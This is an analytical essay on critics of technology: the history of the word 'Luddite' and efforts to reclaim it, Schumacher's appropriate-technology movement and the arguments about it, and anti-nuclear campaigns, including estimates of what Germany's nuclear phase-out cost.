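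When asked whether two of the winners, Musk and Hawking, were personally Luddites, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said "No, of course not" and added that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he argued that talk of doom gave "aid and comfort" to a wider neo-Luddite mood and would frighten policymakers into cutting support for research.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark replied within days of the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also warned about machines more capable than people. If Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They added that investment in AI had reached a record during two years of public worry, including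 a billion dollars for the new research organisation OpenAI, much of it from Musk. This counts against Atkinson's forecast, though nobody can say how much money would have arrived without the warnings.

Russell and Tegmark also said that their aim was to make AI beneficial, not to slow research. This answered ITIF at the time, but Tegmark could not rely on it after his Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Another of their arguments has lasted better. They did want to ban one use of AI, offensive autonomous weapons, but they compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields continued to flourish.

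ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* (2016) made a similar point about treaties, asking whether supporters of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were "all mere Luddites". Its author agreed with ITIF that some alarms, such as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, have no evidence behind them or contradict the evidence, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors. The awards had received little attention by then, and the author doubted that insults would persuade anyone.

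### Denying the label and adopting it

Many people who criticise a technology begin by saying that they are not Luddites. Grammarist, a guide to usage, has examples from the press, including a writer in *Slate* whose opposition to "certain enhancement technologies is no Luddite rejection of technology". The denial takes little effort and can put an audience at ease. But people who do dislike technology can make it too, and anyone who makes it accepts the insulting picture of the original Luddites. The *Slate* writer at least limits the objection to certain technologies, but would still have to explain why those and not others to answer the charge of inconsistency.

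Other critics have adopted the name with very different meanings. Lyons (1979), in *Are Luddites Confused?*, wanted to show that Luddism deserved serious consideration, not that it was correct. He argued that people were likely to misuse new technological powers because "superhuman powers go sour with merely human wisdom", and that sudden, half-blind changes would overwhelm both society and nature. His rule was consistent but very broad, since it covered any technique that could change the world suddenly. He would have worried more about poetry if poets could outdo engineers at this by spreading a new religion.

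In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes for a neo-Luddite manifesto. The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* reports that she described neo-Luddites as "a desperate people" trying to protect their livelihoods, communities and families from destruction. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale went further. The subtitle of his *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) calls the Luddites' campaign a "War on the Industrial Revolution", which fits poorly with the fact that the knitters left standard frames alone. That year Sale smashed a computer on stage in New York and bet the magazine editor Kevin Kelly $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020. He objected to industrial society as a whole, so it is fair to call him anti-progress.

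Merchant, who has worked as a technology columnist, also calls himself a Luddite and sees no conflict between Luddism and loving technology. *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the original Luddites as skilled users of machinery who fought the way employers were using it. He told Michigan Public that the real Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people". He counts the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 as modern Luddites, and thinks most of them would have accepted AI writing tools if they could decide how to use them. Gavin Mueller, who has also written a book on Luddism, calls the strike "a classic Luddite struggle" in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025).

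Changing who owns the technology would settle much of Merchant's objection but none of Sale's. DJangi also writes that the campaign group PauseAI has taken up the Luddite mantle, but PauseAI fits neither position well. It worries about jobs and democracy, as Merchant does, but also about human extinction, which would be just as bad whoever owned the AI.

*We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank that lists Google and Microsoft among its donors, is closer to Merchant's view. It argues that companies, alone or together with governments, should not dictate how everyone else uses AI. It calls for rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and compares them to zoning laws and environmental impact assessments. Most of these limits on particular uses would leave companies free to develop better AI. Monash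 Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021) similarly says that a modern Luddism need not involve smashing devices such as smart fridges.

Some young people who call themselves Luddites mainly restrict their own use of technology, as the Amish do. Fortune (2023) describes New York's Luddite Club, whose members carry flip phones, make crafts and read printed books because they think screens harm their mental health.

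### The case against reclaiming the name

Merchant's explanation of why the insult worked is also a reason to avoid the name: "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser." The Luddites did lose. Britain had about 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and only 7,000 some sixty years later, according to DJangi's article. The Luddites also burned mills and killed a manufacturer, so a campaigner who takes their name invites questions about violence.

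Gyges makes the fullest case against reviving the name. Citing the historian Richard Jones, Gyges objects mainly that the Luddites were elite craftsmen protecting a closed trade. Yorkshire croppers served seven-year apprenticeships, and the Nottinghamshire knitters complained about "colts", workers who had not served one. Jones puts the movement at no more than a couple of thousand people, in an industry that employed a million. The new machines gave work to women and unskilled men whom the craftsmen wanted to keep out. Gyges thinks workers deserve a say in how technology changes their jobs, but that this idea "has better champions", such as the American labour leader Eugene Debs, who organised workers of every skill, race and sex.

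Gyges overstates some of this. The number of machine-breakers is a poor measure of their support, since several times as many people signed the knitters' petition in 1812. Gyges also compares the Luddites to the Khmer Rouge, while admitting that the scale of the violence was incomparable. The claim that they "beat women in the streets" rests mainly on attacks in the Scottish cotton trade, where male spinners drove women out of the mills and killed one woman's mother. Engels describes what looks like the same murder and blames it on the Glasgow spinners' union. These attacks are weak evidence against the Luddites of Nottingham and Yorkshire, and they count at least as much against the unions Gyges prefers.

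The point about the closed trade is much stronger, as the attacks on frames worked by women show. Merchant describes the Luddites as opponents of exploitation but gives little attention to workers who would have gained from the machines. Modern campaigners who call themselves Luddites can expect critics to ask whose jobs they are protecting and who loses as a result.

The name also needs explaining every time someone uses it. The Brookings commentary opens with two paragraphs assuring readers that the Luddites did not fear or hate technology, then turns to AI. Anyone who reads only the headline will probably take "Luddite" in the ordinary sense.

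## The appropriate technology movement, 1965 to the 1980s

Unlike the Luddites, E. F. Schumacher offered alternatives to the machines he objected to. Schumacher, a German-born economist at Britain's National Coal Board, thought rich countries were sending poor ones the wrong equipment, and in the mid-1960s he and some colleagues began looking for equipment that would suit poor countries better. He called it intermediate technology. The movement that grew out of his work preferred the name appropriate technology, meaning tools chosen to fit local skills, capital and surroundings.

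### What a workplace costs

Schumacher (1973), in *Small is Beautiful*, ranked technologies by the cost of the equipment each worker needs. To show the size of the gap, he used symbolic figures of £1 per workplace for the traditional tools of a typical poor country and £1,000 for the plant of a rich country. He wanted something in between, at about £100. He put the real cost of a modern workplace at about £2,000.

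Suppose a district has 10,000 people out of work and £1 million to spend on equipment. The money would employ only 1,000 of them if each workplace cost £1,000, but all 10,000 if each cost £100. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes a similar calculation by Schumacher, in which the money that would create five million jobs a year at £150 each would create only half a million at £1,500.

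Schumacher also thought that expensive workplaces could not spread. In rich countries, the equipment for one job cost about as much as a worker earned in a year, so someone who saved a month's pay every year could buy it after twelve years. Where the equipment cost ten years' pay, the same saver would need 120 years. He argued that villagers could not copy such expensive factories, which destroyed traditional jobs faster than they created new ones. The people who lost their work drifted to the cities, which had no jobs for them either.

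He had visited a textile mill in Africa whose manager was proud that it was as advanced as any in the world. The manager had automated it because workers new to industry would make mistakes, and he described his task as "to eliminate the human factor". He had to import the machines, the senior managers and the maintenance staff. He also imported cotton, because the fibres of the local crop were too short for the quality of yarn he wanted.

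Schumacher proposed creating workplaces where people already lived. These would use cheap equipment, simple methods and mainly local materials to make goods mainly for local use. He accepted that only modern industry could make some goods, and he did not ask poor countries to stop building it. But he thought poor people mostly needed simple things, such as building materials, clothing and farm tools, which small workshops could make.

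He denied that this was a step backwards. People too often assumed, he wrote, that rejecting the machinery of Western industry meant rejecting science. He thought the real achievement of science was "the accumulation of precise knowledge", which people could apply in many ways. His rule therefore allowed advanced engineering, and one of his examples was a new kind of small oil refinery, designed to process between 5,000 and 30,000 barrels a day as cheaply as a much bigger one.

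### Kaldor's objection

In 1964 Schumacher presented his idea to a conference on development at Cambridge. According to *Between the 'Hand-Loom' and the 'Samson Stripper'* (Leonard, 2022), the economists there, led by Nicholas Kaldor, attacked it. The two men knew each other well, since both had helped ghost-write William Beveridge's wartime book on full employment. Kaldor accused Schumacher of promoting the waste of capital and the production of uncompetitive goods.

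*E.F. Schumacher vs. Liberal Technocrats on Third World Development* (Carson, 2006) quotes Kaldor's argument at length. Kaldor argued that a poor country has limited capital and a limited supply of "wages goods", the food and other necessities on which workers spend their pay. It can therefore employ only so many people, he reasoned, and should give them the most productive machines available. He said research had shown that modern machinery yields more output per unit of capital, and suggested that a tenfold increase in capital per worker might raise output per worker twentyfold.

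Whether modern plant produces more in total depends on that ratio. The figures in this table are invented. They assume a budget of £1 million and that a worker with intermediate equipment produces £50 worth of goods a year.

| Equipment | Workplaces | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, at £100 each | 10,000 | £50 | £500,000 |
| Modern, at £1,000 each, if each worker produces 20 times as much | 1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000,000 |
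| Modern, at £1,000 each, if each worker produces 5 times as much | 1,000 | £250 | £250,000 |

A modern workplace costs ten times as much as an intermediate one, so the same money equips ten times as many people at the intermediate level. Choosing modern plant therefore raises total output only if it makes each worker more than ten times as productive. With Kaldor's ratio of twenty, it doubles total output, while a ratio of five would halve it. Someone who cares only about jobs can ignore the ratio, since it doesn't affect how many people the money equips.

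Kaldor also cared about growth, which depends on how much is left to invest after people have consumed what they need. If each worker consumes £40 a year, again an invented figure, intermediate equipment leaves £10 per worker, or £100,000 in all. Modern plant leaves £210,000 even in the unfavourable case, where each worker produces only £250. On this reckoning, modern plant is better for growth even when its total output is lower.

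But the 9,000 people without jobs also have to eat. If their relatives support them at £20 a year each, that takes £180,000 and leaves only £30,000 to invest. Schumacher made the same point without the figures. The unemployed were already consumers, he wrote, "on however miserable a level", and anything they produced would be a gain. This is a good reply when the ratio is low, but it fails if Kaldor's ratio is right, because modern plant would then leave £780,000 to invest even after the £180,000 is spent.

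Schumacher denied that capital necessarily becomes more productive when a country concentrates it on fewer workers. Machines raise output per worker, he argued, but can raise or lower output per pound invested. He also thought that advanced machines in poor districts often stood idle for lack of materials, spare parts or transport, so their performance in rich countries was a bad guide to their performance there. He cited design studies which had found that products made with intermediate technology could be cheaper than those of city factories, but gave no figures from the studies. His clearest numbers were provisional ones for ammonia plants, where a small "package plant" cost about $30,000 per ton of daily capacity and a larger conventional plant about $50,000.

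The ratio has to be measured for each product, because it cannot be inferred for cloth or bricks from one example in the chemical industry or from Kaldor's general statement about "research". Schumacher would not have relied on the ratio alone, though. He thought it more important that "everybody should produce something" than that a few should produce a great deal, even where total output was smaller for a time.

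### Coal cutters at home, hand tools abroad

Schumacher was helping to mechanise British coal mines while he was recommending simple tools to India. He worked for the coal board until 1970, served on a committee that oversaw pit closures, and defended the use of heavy coal-cutting machines. This was consistent with his stated rule that modern industry, having developed where capital was plentiful and labour was short, suited places like that.

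Leonard shows that Schumacher did dislike industrial society. In a lecture from around 1960 called "The Double-life of a Post-modern Economist", Schumacher implied that he had no real interest in productivity. His essays in the magazine *Resurgence* attacked modern industry as a whole, and he had written in the 1950s that relying on nuclear energy was a more appalling prospect than the hydrogen bomb. The arithmetic about workplaces does not depend on this dislike, however.

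Schumacher's colleagues were practical about the technology they accepted. In 1965 (some accounts say 1966) he and about twenty volunteers founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London. Two years later they published *Tools for Progress*, a catalogue of equipment and its British suppliers. It listed a rice huller, a hand-powered loom for making mats, and a plough that a farmer could convert into a harrow or a hoe. It also carried advertisements for artificial fertiliser, chemical crop sprayers and smoke bombs for greenhouses, some of which contained DDT. Schumacher belonged to the Soil Association, which promoted organic farming, so the group was clearly not enforcing his personal tastes.

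The group designed equipment as well as listing it. Egg producers in Zambia wanted cartons made from waste paper, but the smallest machine available had to make a million a month to cover its costs, and the country needed only a million a year. Real Life's *Appropriate Measures* describes how the group designed a smaller, affordable machine whose output could grow with demand. Kaldor's objection is weak here, because a machine that would sit idle eleven months a year is a poor use of capital.

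### The complaint about second-best tools

Many of the Indian and African delegates at Cambridge sided with Kaldor and wanted the most advanced technology they could get. Schumacher summarised their complaint as "You are trying to withhold the best". He answered that this was the voice of people who were not in need, whereas the poor had neither the best nor the second best. The delegates may well have been better off than the villagers he had in mind, but Schumacher was not a villager himself, and he offered no evidence that villagers disagreed with the delegates.

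Opinion within poor countries was divided. D. R. Gadgil, who directed an economics institute in Poona, wanted India's national laboratories to concentrate on intermediate technology, because rich countries would never do that work for India. Mohandas Gandhi had championed the spinning wheel long before Schumacher wrote about villages. Fressoli and Arond's *Technology for Autonomy and Resistance* describes how local groups in South America built their own networks and adapted the movement's ideas to the region's needs.

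*An Introduction to AT* (Greene, 1978), a journalist's survey of the movement, mentions critics who still suspected that rich countries were handing out second-rate technology and keeping the best for themselves. A Soviet paper distributed at an international conference had called the whole idea a Western trick to stop poor countries from developing. In *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?* (1982), the Marxist economist Arghiri Emmanuel argued that technology designed to suit a poor country would help to keep it poor.

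Emmanuel's worry is strongest where Kaldor's ratio is high. If advanced machines produce much more per pound, a country that chooses simpler ones will have less to invest each year and will fall further behind. Where the ratio is low, the simpler machines leave more to invest, and the country can buy better ones later. Schumacher meant the £100 workplace as a step up from the £1 one, and his argument did not require anyone to stay at that level.

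Official approval made some critics more suspicious. The development centre of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing on appropriate technology in 1976, and the World Bank moved in the same direction later in the decade. Dickson (1981), in *The Politics of Alternative Technology*, argued that these institutions wanted patterns of growth that would not threaten private capital. Multinational companies had noticed that they could sell more by adapting their products to poor countries, and Ford was trying to design a car for these markets.

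Ricardo Navarro, who ran an appropriate technology centre in El Salvador, contributed a short piece to Dickson's article. He supported the movement but feared that it could become "a subtle new form of economic exploitation". He pointed out that "any technology is appropriate for something", including maximising a company's profits. He wanted to reserve the word "appropriate" for technology that helped to liberate oppressed people.

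Navarro had found a weakness in the movement's rule to "use what fits", which excludes nothing until someone says what the technology has to fit. Many supporters instead judged technologies by a list of features, such as small, cheap and simple, which was at least easy to apply. In *Technology Choice*, Willoughby (1990) thought such lists were a mistake, citing work by A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues in Bangalore on biogas digesters, tanks that turn dung into fuel. In villages where a few landowners held most of the land, small digesters widened the gap between those landowners and the poor peasants. Larger ones, owned and run by groups of peasants, would have helped the poor more.

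Willoughby therefore defined appropriateness as fit with a particular place and time, including its politics and its people's aims. He presented this as a way out of the argument between supporters and opponents of technology. His definition gives the right result for the digesters, but it's hard to campaign on because the same machine may be appropriate in one village but not in the next.

### The American programmes

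Minnesota Public Radio (MPR 1977) reported that *Small is Beautiful* had sold more than 300,000 copies by March 1977. Schumacher toured the United States for six weeks that year, filled halls and met President Carter. He died a few months later. His American supporters had their own reasons for taking up his ideas. Their country had plenty of capital, but they worried about pollution, expensive oil and the power of large institutions. Greene's list of what most of them wanted includes small scale, community control, renewable resources and creative work.

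Congress funded a National Center for Appropriate Technology (NCAT) in Butte, Montana, to develop cheap ways for poor households to save energy. By NCAT's own account, it began with a federal grant of $3,086,546 for fiscal year 1977 from the Community Services Administration, an anti-poverty agency. Between 1977 and 1981 it awarded about 360 small grants, totalling $2.7 million, to community groups. One paid for a solar heating system at a tribal fish hatchery in Nevada. The Department of Energy ran a larger grants programme, and the government's aid agency funded a separate organisation, Appropriate Technology International, for work abroad.

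In California, Governor Jerry Brown insisted that each member of his staff get a copy of Schumacher's book, and in May 1976 he created an Office of Appropriate Technology by executive order. Its budget started at about $300,000, and two years later the legislature approved a request for $800,000 (Castaneda, 2021, *An Agency of Ideas*). The office bought fifty bicycles for state employees, trained solar installers, and promoted a "gassifier" that made fuel from walnut shells and other waste. Sim Van der Ryn, its first director, told the magazine *Rain* (1977) that most government departments promoted bigness, so he wanted one that would "promote smallness".

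The office advised, gave grants and ran demonstrations but banned nothing, so it offers a fairly clean test of whether people who supply an alternative escape the anti-progress charge. Its opponents mostly mocked the machines it liked rather than accusing it of hating machines. Paul Priolo, the Republican leader in the state assembly, complained that California had tremendous problems and was getting "wood chips and windmills". Evelle Younger, who ran against Brown in 1978, mocked a solar-powered cow-washer, which the office had considered as a way to cut dairies' energy use and had dropped. A newspaper reporter compared the office's travelling exhibition to a snake-oil wagon.

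Bob Judd, who became director in 1978, tried to change this image. He wanted to get away from bib overalls and organic gardening, and said that the office dealt in "macho, economic, self-made-man kinds of things". The legislature asked for evidence of savings, and in 1980 the office estimated that it had produced benefits of $15.2 million over two years, against costs of $2.2 million. Some of its estimates were generous, such as the $100,000 a year in indirect benefits it credited to the travelling exhibition. But they seem to have helped persuade the legislature, which voted that year to give the office a permanent basis in law. The vote was 22 to 10 in the senate, with seven Republicans in favour, and 68 to 3 in the assembly.

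The movement's position on national energy policy, which involved giving something up, aroused stronger feelings. Most supporters opposed nuclear power, and Amory Lovins, their best-known thinker after Schumacher, wanted decentralised solar energy instead. The electric utilities' association devoted a whole issue of its magazine to attacking this thinking. Greene quotes a warning from it that even toying with such ideas could begin "an irreversible process leading downward". At the other extreme, the editor of a movement newsletter called appropriate technology possibly "the most important revolution in human thought since the Renaissance", though nine out of ten people Greene asked had never heard of it.

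Some of the movement's admirers could hardly be called enemies of technology. Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had spent much of his career designing nuclear weapons, called it "a remarkable explosion of creativity". Brown ran for president in 1980 on the slogan "Protect the Earth, serve the people, explore the universe" and proposed doubling the space budget. Some critics thought the movement was too fond of technology. According to Real Life, contemporaries such as Ivan Illich wanted firm limits on technology and a reorganised society, whereas many readers thought Schumacher was recommending new gadgets.

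Offering an alternative therefore gave the movement some protection, but also gave critics something new to attack. Critics in California called the alternative silly, and those in poor countries called it inferior. The movement could answer the first complaint with evidence about savings, at least for a majority of legislators. The second was harder to answer because the people recommending the simpler tools lived in countries that used the advanced ones.

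### How the money ended

The programmes lost their support soon after 1980. The Reagan administration closed the Community Services Administration, and NCAT's staff fell from more than 100 to five. The Department of Energy's grants programme ended too. In California, George Deukmejian won the governorship in 1982, two years after the 68 to 3 vote, on a promise to cut spending. Judd learned at the office Christmas party that the new governor would dismiss the entire staff, and protested that the office saved more than it cost.

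In a 1993 article, the historian Carroll Pursell examined why the American movement declined. According to a summary in the student journal Semantron (2025), he argued that government subsidies and investment continued to go to large-scale industry because it was so deeply embedded in the economy. NCAT's budget supports this explanation. It received $3 million for its first year, when, by its own account, billions were going into high-technology answers to the energy crisis. Pursell's argument better explains why the programmes stayed small than why they closed when they did, which had more to do with two elections.

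Peterson (2008), in *Appropriate Technology*, notes that "high technology" came to suggest waste and lost jobs in the 1970s, but that computers made the phrase attractive again. The energy crisis had also eased, which weakened the most urgent reason for the American programmes.

NCAT still exists because it changed its work. In 1983 the Department of Energy hired it to evaluate 2,200 final reports from the department's cancelled grants programme, and in 1987 the Department of Agriculture began paying it to advise farmers on using fewer chemicals. The idea of appropriate technology outlasted the agencies that first funded it, though NCAT's historians admit that the centre's focus on poor households became harder to maintain.

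### Whether the tools were any good

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had built the equipment. Witold Rybczynski, an architect, had worked on composting toilets and published a successful booklet called *Stop the Five Gallon Flush*. His book *Paper heroes* first appeared in 1980, and the 1991 edition had a subtitle questioning whether appropriate technology was a "panacea or pipe dream". Kirkus Reviews' *Taming the Tiger* calls it a first-rate critique by a practitioner. A blog review, This Public Address' *Paper Heroes* (2019), describes the book as cynical but kind, and says most of the movement's literature makes many promises but gives few well-executed examples.

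Paul Polak, who sold irrigation equipment to poor farmers, was harsher. In *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (2010), he wrote that the movement had died about ten years earlier because its leaders were "well-intentioned tinkerers instead of hard-nosed entrepreneurs". He recalled meeting a young engineer who had designed a combined plough, cultivator and cart for African farmers and had no idea what it would cost. A widely publicised project to supply such tools later wasted millions of dollars and failed because small farmers could not afford them. Polak knew of only a handful of the movement's designs that had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them.

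Polak is careless about history. He says a book published in 1973 inspired Jawaharlal Nehru, who died in 1964. But his complaint about prices is serious, because Schumacher defined intermediate technology by its cost. A tool that poor farmers cannot buy fails Schumacher's test as well as Polak's. Peterson describes a later example, a pump that children drive by playing on a roundabout. Each pump costs several thousand dollars, so a charity usually has to pay.

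Polak's own success was the treadle pump, which a farmer works by foot to lift water for crops. It sold for $25, including the well. His organisation, IDE, which sold the pumps, reports sales of more than 2.5 million, but this figure does not show how many remained in use. Still, the sales are the best evidence against the complaint about second-best tools, since farmers who thought the pump an insult did not have to buy it. They may have preferred a motor pump but could not afford one, which was Schumacher's argument. The treadle pump needs no electricity and is simple enough to repair locally, but it works only where the water lies within about ten metres of the surface.

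The pump's sales are therefore evidence against the movement's methods more than against its idea. Polak thought designers should start from a price the customer would pay, whereas many in the movement had started from a device they admired and then looked for a donor. When donors lost patience, the German and Dutch organisations closed, and Appropriate Technology International lost its funding from Congress.

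Schumacher's London group is the main exception. It changed its name to Practical Action, and Polak described it in 2010 as "still going strong". He partly credited donations from a healthy mailing list of *Small is Beautiful* admirers, so the group had survived without passing his market test.

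## Opposition to nuclear power by supporters of renewable energy

The American physicist Amory Lovins made the appropriate technology movement's fullest case for replacing nuclear power with renewable energy in a 10,000-word essay, which *Foreign Affairs* published in October 1976. He was then working for the British branch of Friends of the Earth.

### The soft energy path

In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) contrasted two paths the United States might follow over the next fifty years. The "hard path" was the existing policy of more drilling and ever more giant coal and nuclear plants. The "soft path" combined much more efficient use of energy with a gradual move to renewable sources.

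Lovins set five criteria for a soft technology. It runs on a renewable flow such as sunlight, wind or plant matter. It is one of many different sources, each making a modest contribution. Users can understand it without specialist training. Its size and location suit the job. The quality of its energy, by which he meant how many kinds of work the energy can do, also suits the job. Electricity can drive a motor or a computer, but a power station burns roughly three units of fuel to deliver one unit of electricity, so using it to warm a room by a few degrees is wasteful, which Lovins compared to cutting butter with a chainsaw.

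The rule is fairly consistent, but it excludes much more than reactors. A large coal-fired station fails it too, and arguably so does a modern offshore wind farm, which is renewable but neither small nor simple. Most supporters of renewable energy have since kept the requirement that energy be renewable and dropped the requirements about size and simplicity.

Lovins did not expect solar energy to replace reactors at once, so he accepted fossil fuels as a bridge, including a temporary expansion of coal mining. But he thought the two paths were mutually exclusive, because they would compete for the same money, skills and political attention. That competition is a much stronger reason not to build a new reactor than to close one that is already paid for.

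Lovins also feared that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons and put energy in the hands of a remote technical elite. In *Plowboy interviews Amory Lovins*, a 1977 interview in the back-to-the-land magazine Mother Earth News, he said that finding a clean, cheap and abundant source of energy would be little short of disastrous, because of what people might do with it. Critics have quoted this ever since, with some reason, because a person who holds that view would not accept even a perfectly safe reactor. But Lovins spent the following decades promoting more efficient buildings, cars and factories, which suggests that he did not oppose technology in general.

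His forecasts were right about energy demand but wrong about supply. In 2012 RMI, the institute he co-founded, reported that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of efficiency, close to what the soft-path graph in his essay showed. RMI also conceded that the country still relied on fossil fuels.

### Delay, lawsuits and rising costs

A few countries, including Italy, banned nuclear power outright. Elsewhere, its opponents more often made reactors slow and expensive to build. In the United States, a federal court ruled in 1971 that regulators had to fully review each plant's environmental effects, which gave local groups many more decisions to challenge. On Long Island, the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant. The owners finished the plant for about $6 billion, but it never operated commercially. In Germany,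 the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich had been in commercial service for about a year when a court annulled its building permit in 1988.

Delay is costly because a company pays interest on a half-built reactor that earns nothing. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, adds a longer-term effect. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction, as has happened with solar and wind power. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs discouraged new orders.

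The group's estimate that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold probably overstates the influence of campaigners and regulators. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis and higher interest rates would have led utilities to cancel plants even without protests. Costs also rose in France, though less steeply, and opponents had much less influence there.

### Germany and France

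Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with protests at reactor sites in the 1970s and helped found the Green party. Support grew after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when fallout reached much of the country. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as partners of the Social Democrats. Their coalition banned new reactors and, in June 2001, signed an agreement with the operators to close the existing ones gradually.

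A centre-right coalition under Angela Merkel then extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. The government abandoned the extension soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following weeks. The government took eight older reactors offline and had decided by May to close all seventeen by 2022. After a short delay during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the last three closed in April 2023. Nuclear power had supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011.

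France began building reactors on a huge scale in 1974 and kept them. They produced about three-quarters of its electricity in 2010 and about two-thirds in 2024. The French parliament voted in 2015 to cut the share to half, but abandoned that target in 2023. France now burns almost no coal for electricity, while coal still produced about a fifth of Germany's in 2024.

Some of that gap comes from coal rather than protest, since Germany had large coalfields and a powerful mining industry, while France had much less coal. The French system has its own weakness. In 2022 corrosion and maintenance shut down so many reactors at once that France, normally a large exporter of electricity, had to import it.

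### What replaced the German reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the effects of closing ten German reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power stations to predict each station's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They then ran the model twice for every hour, once with the closures and once without them. Because reactors are cheap to run, keeping them on would have left less demand for other stations to meet.

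*The Unintended Consequences*, an infographic by Winters for mechanical engineers, gives the resulting yearly averages, with electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours.

| | With the closures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 |
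| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 |
| Deaths from power-station pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

Fossil fuels, mainly hard coal, replaced about four-fifths of the lost output. Germany covered nearly all the rest by selling less electricity abroad. Economists describe this as an increase in net imports, though Germany remained an exporter throughout.

Germany's coal-fired electricity output stayed roughly level from 2010 to 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled. The new wind and solar power largely made up for the closed reactors when it could have replaced coal.

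Jarvis and colleagues then used each station's emissions and earlier research on the health damage they cause to estimate that the extra smoke led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year. At $7.9 million per life, a standard way of pricing risks of death, that comes to $8.7 billion. Extra carbon dioxide added $1.8 billion and higher operating costs $1.6 billion. With smaller items included, the closures cost about $12.2 billion a year.

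The estimate of deaths is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. When the economists checked it against readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, they got $4.3 billion in damage from deaths, about half the main figure. That method covered fewer pollutants and only people living within twenty kilometres of a station, so it probably missed some of the harm. The main figure may also be too low. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that the figure leaves out people in neighbouring countries, who breathe some of the same smoke.

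In the later journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) extended their data to 2019 and lowered their estimate of the cost to €3–8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is well below the original estimate. Their main findings did not change: coal and trade still replaced most of the lost power, and deaths from air pollution were still the largest cost. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the 2020 version and is best cited to it.

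WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by an environmental group that supports nuclear power, gives a much higher total of 24,000 premature deaths, partly because it covers more years and more closures. The group also assumes that the replacement power was dirtier. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, an article about an earlier version of the report, assumes that fossil fuels replace all of the roughly 800 TWh of lost nuclear output and estimates that this releases 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour lost, compared with about 0.7 in the economists' study, which allows for trade and for some replacement by gas.

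People can also respond to lost power by using less of it, which can be harmful. Jarvis and colleagues cite research on Japan, where the closures after Fukushima raised electricity prices. Households used less energy, and more people died in very cold weather.

### The safe stasis fallacy

The post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* takes its name from an idea of Lewis Anslow, who criticised the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". According to the post, delaying reactors led to more coal use because demand for electricity kept growing, even though opponents of nuclear power were not campaigning for coal.

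This is a fair criticism of a campaign that stopped a reactor without considering what would replace it. It is less fair to Lovins, who had written at length about replacements and wanted efficiency and renewables first, with coal as a stopgap. Germany did close to the reverse, since large coal stations also broke his rule. The government planned to close the last reactor in 2022, but in 2020 it allowed coal plants to run until 2038. Germany used coal, a bad substitute, instead of the good one campaigners had proposed because the coal plants already existed.

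According to the post, the choice between stasis and progress is between two sets of risks, and stasis is not necessarily more dangerous in a given case. For nuclear power, that means comparing the harm from coal with the harm from accidents and waste. The post does not conclude that people should never hold a technology back.

### What the closures prevented

Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there and stops it producing waste. Jarvis and colleagues valued these benefits at $0.2 billion a year, based on earlier estimates of about $3 per megawatt-hour. When they used ten times the per-megawatt-hour estimate, the benefits rose to only about $2 billion.

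The economists also worked out how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. Suppose the closures cost $12 billion a year for 21 years, or about $250 billion in all, and an accident like Fukushima costs $750 billion, the top of one Japanese estimate. The closures would break even if they eliminated a one-in-three chance of such an accident. One study they cited put the chance at 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years for all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors, so if they were of average safety, the chance of an accident there over 21 years would have been about 1 per cent or less.

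At the bottom of the revised range, the break-even chance would fall to roughly one in ten, still far above that estimate. A very cautious government might still give up a great deal to avoid a disaster that could make a region uninhabitable. Estimates of very rare accidents also rest on few cases. Both considerations matter, but they would have to outweigh a steady toll of deaths that nobody disputes in principle.

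A harder objection to answer is that the closures may have led to more renewable power. The main calculation assumes the same wind and solar output with and without the closures. But after deciding in 2011 to close the reactors, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity. If the closures were the reason, some of the new wind and solar power should count as a benefit of the policy. When the economists assumed that the policy added 30 TWh a year of renewable output by the end of the period, the estimated cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

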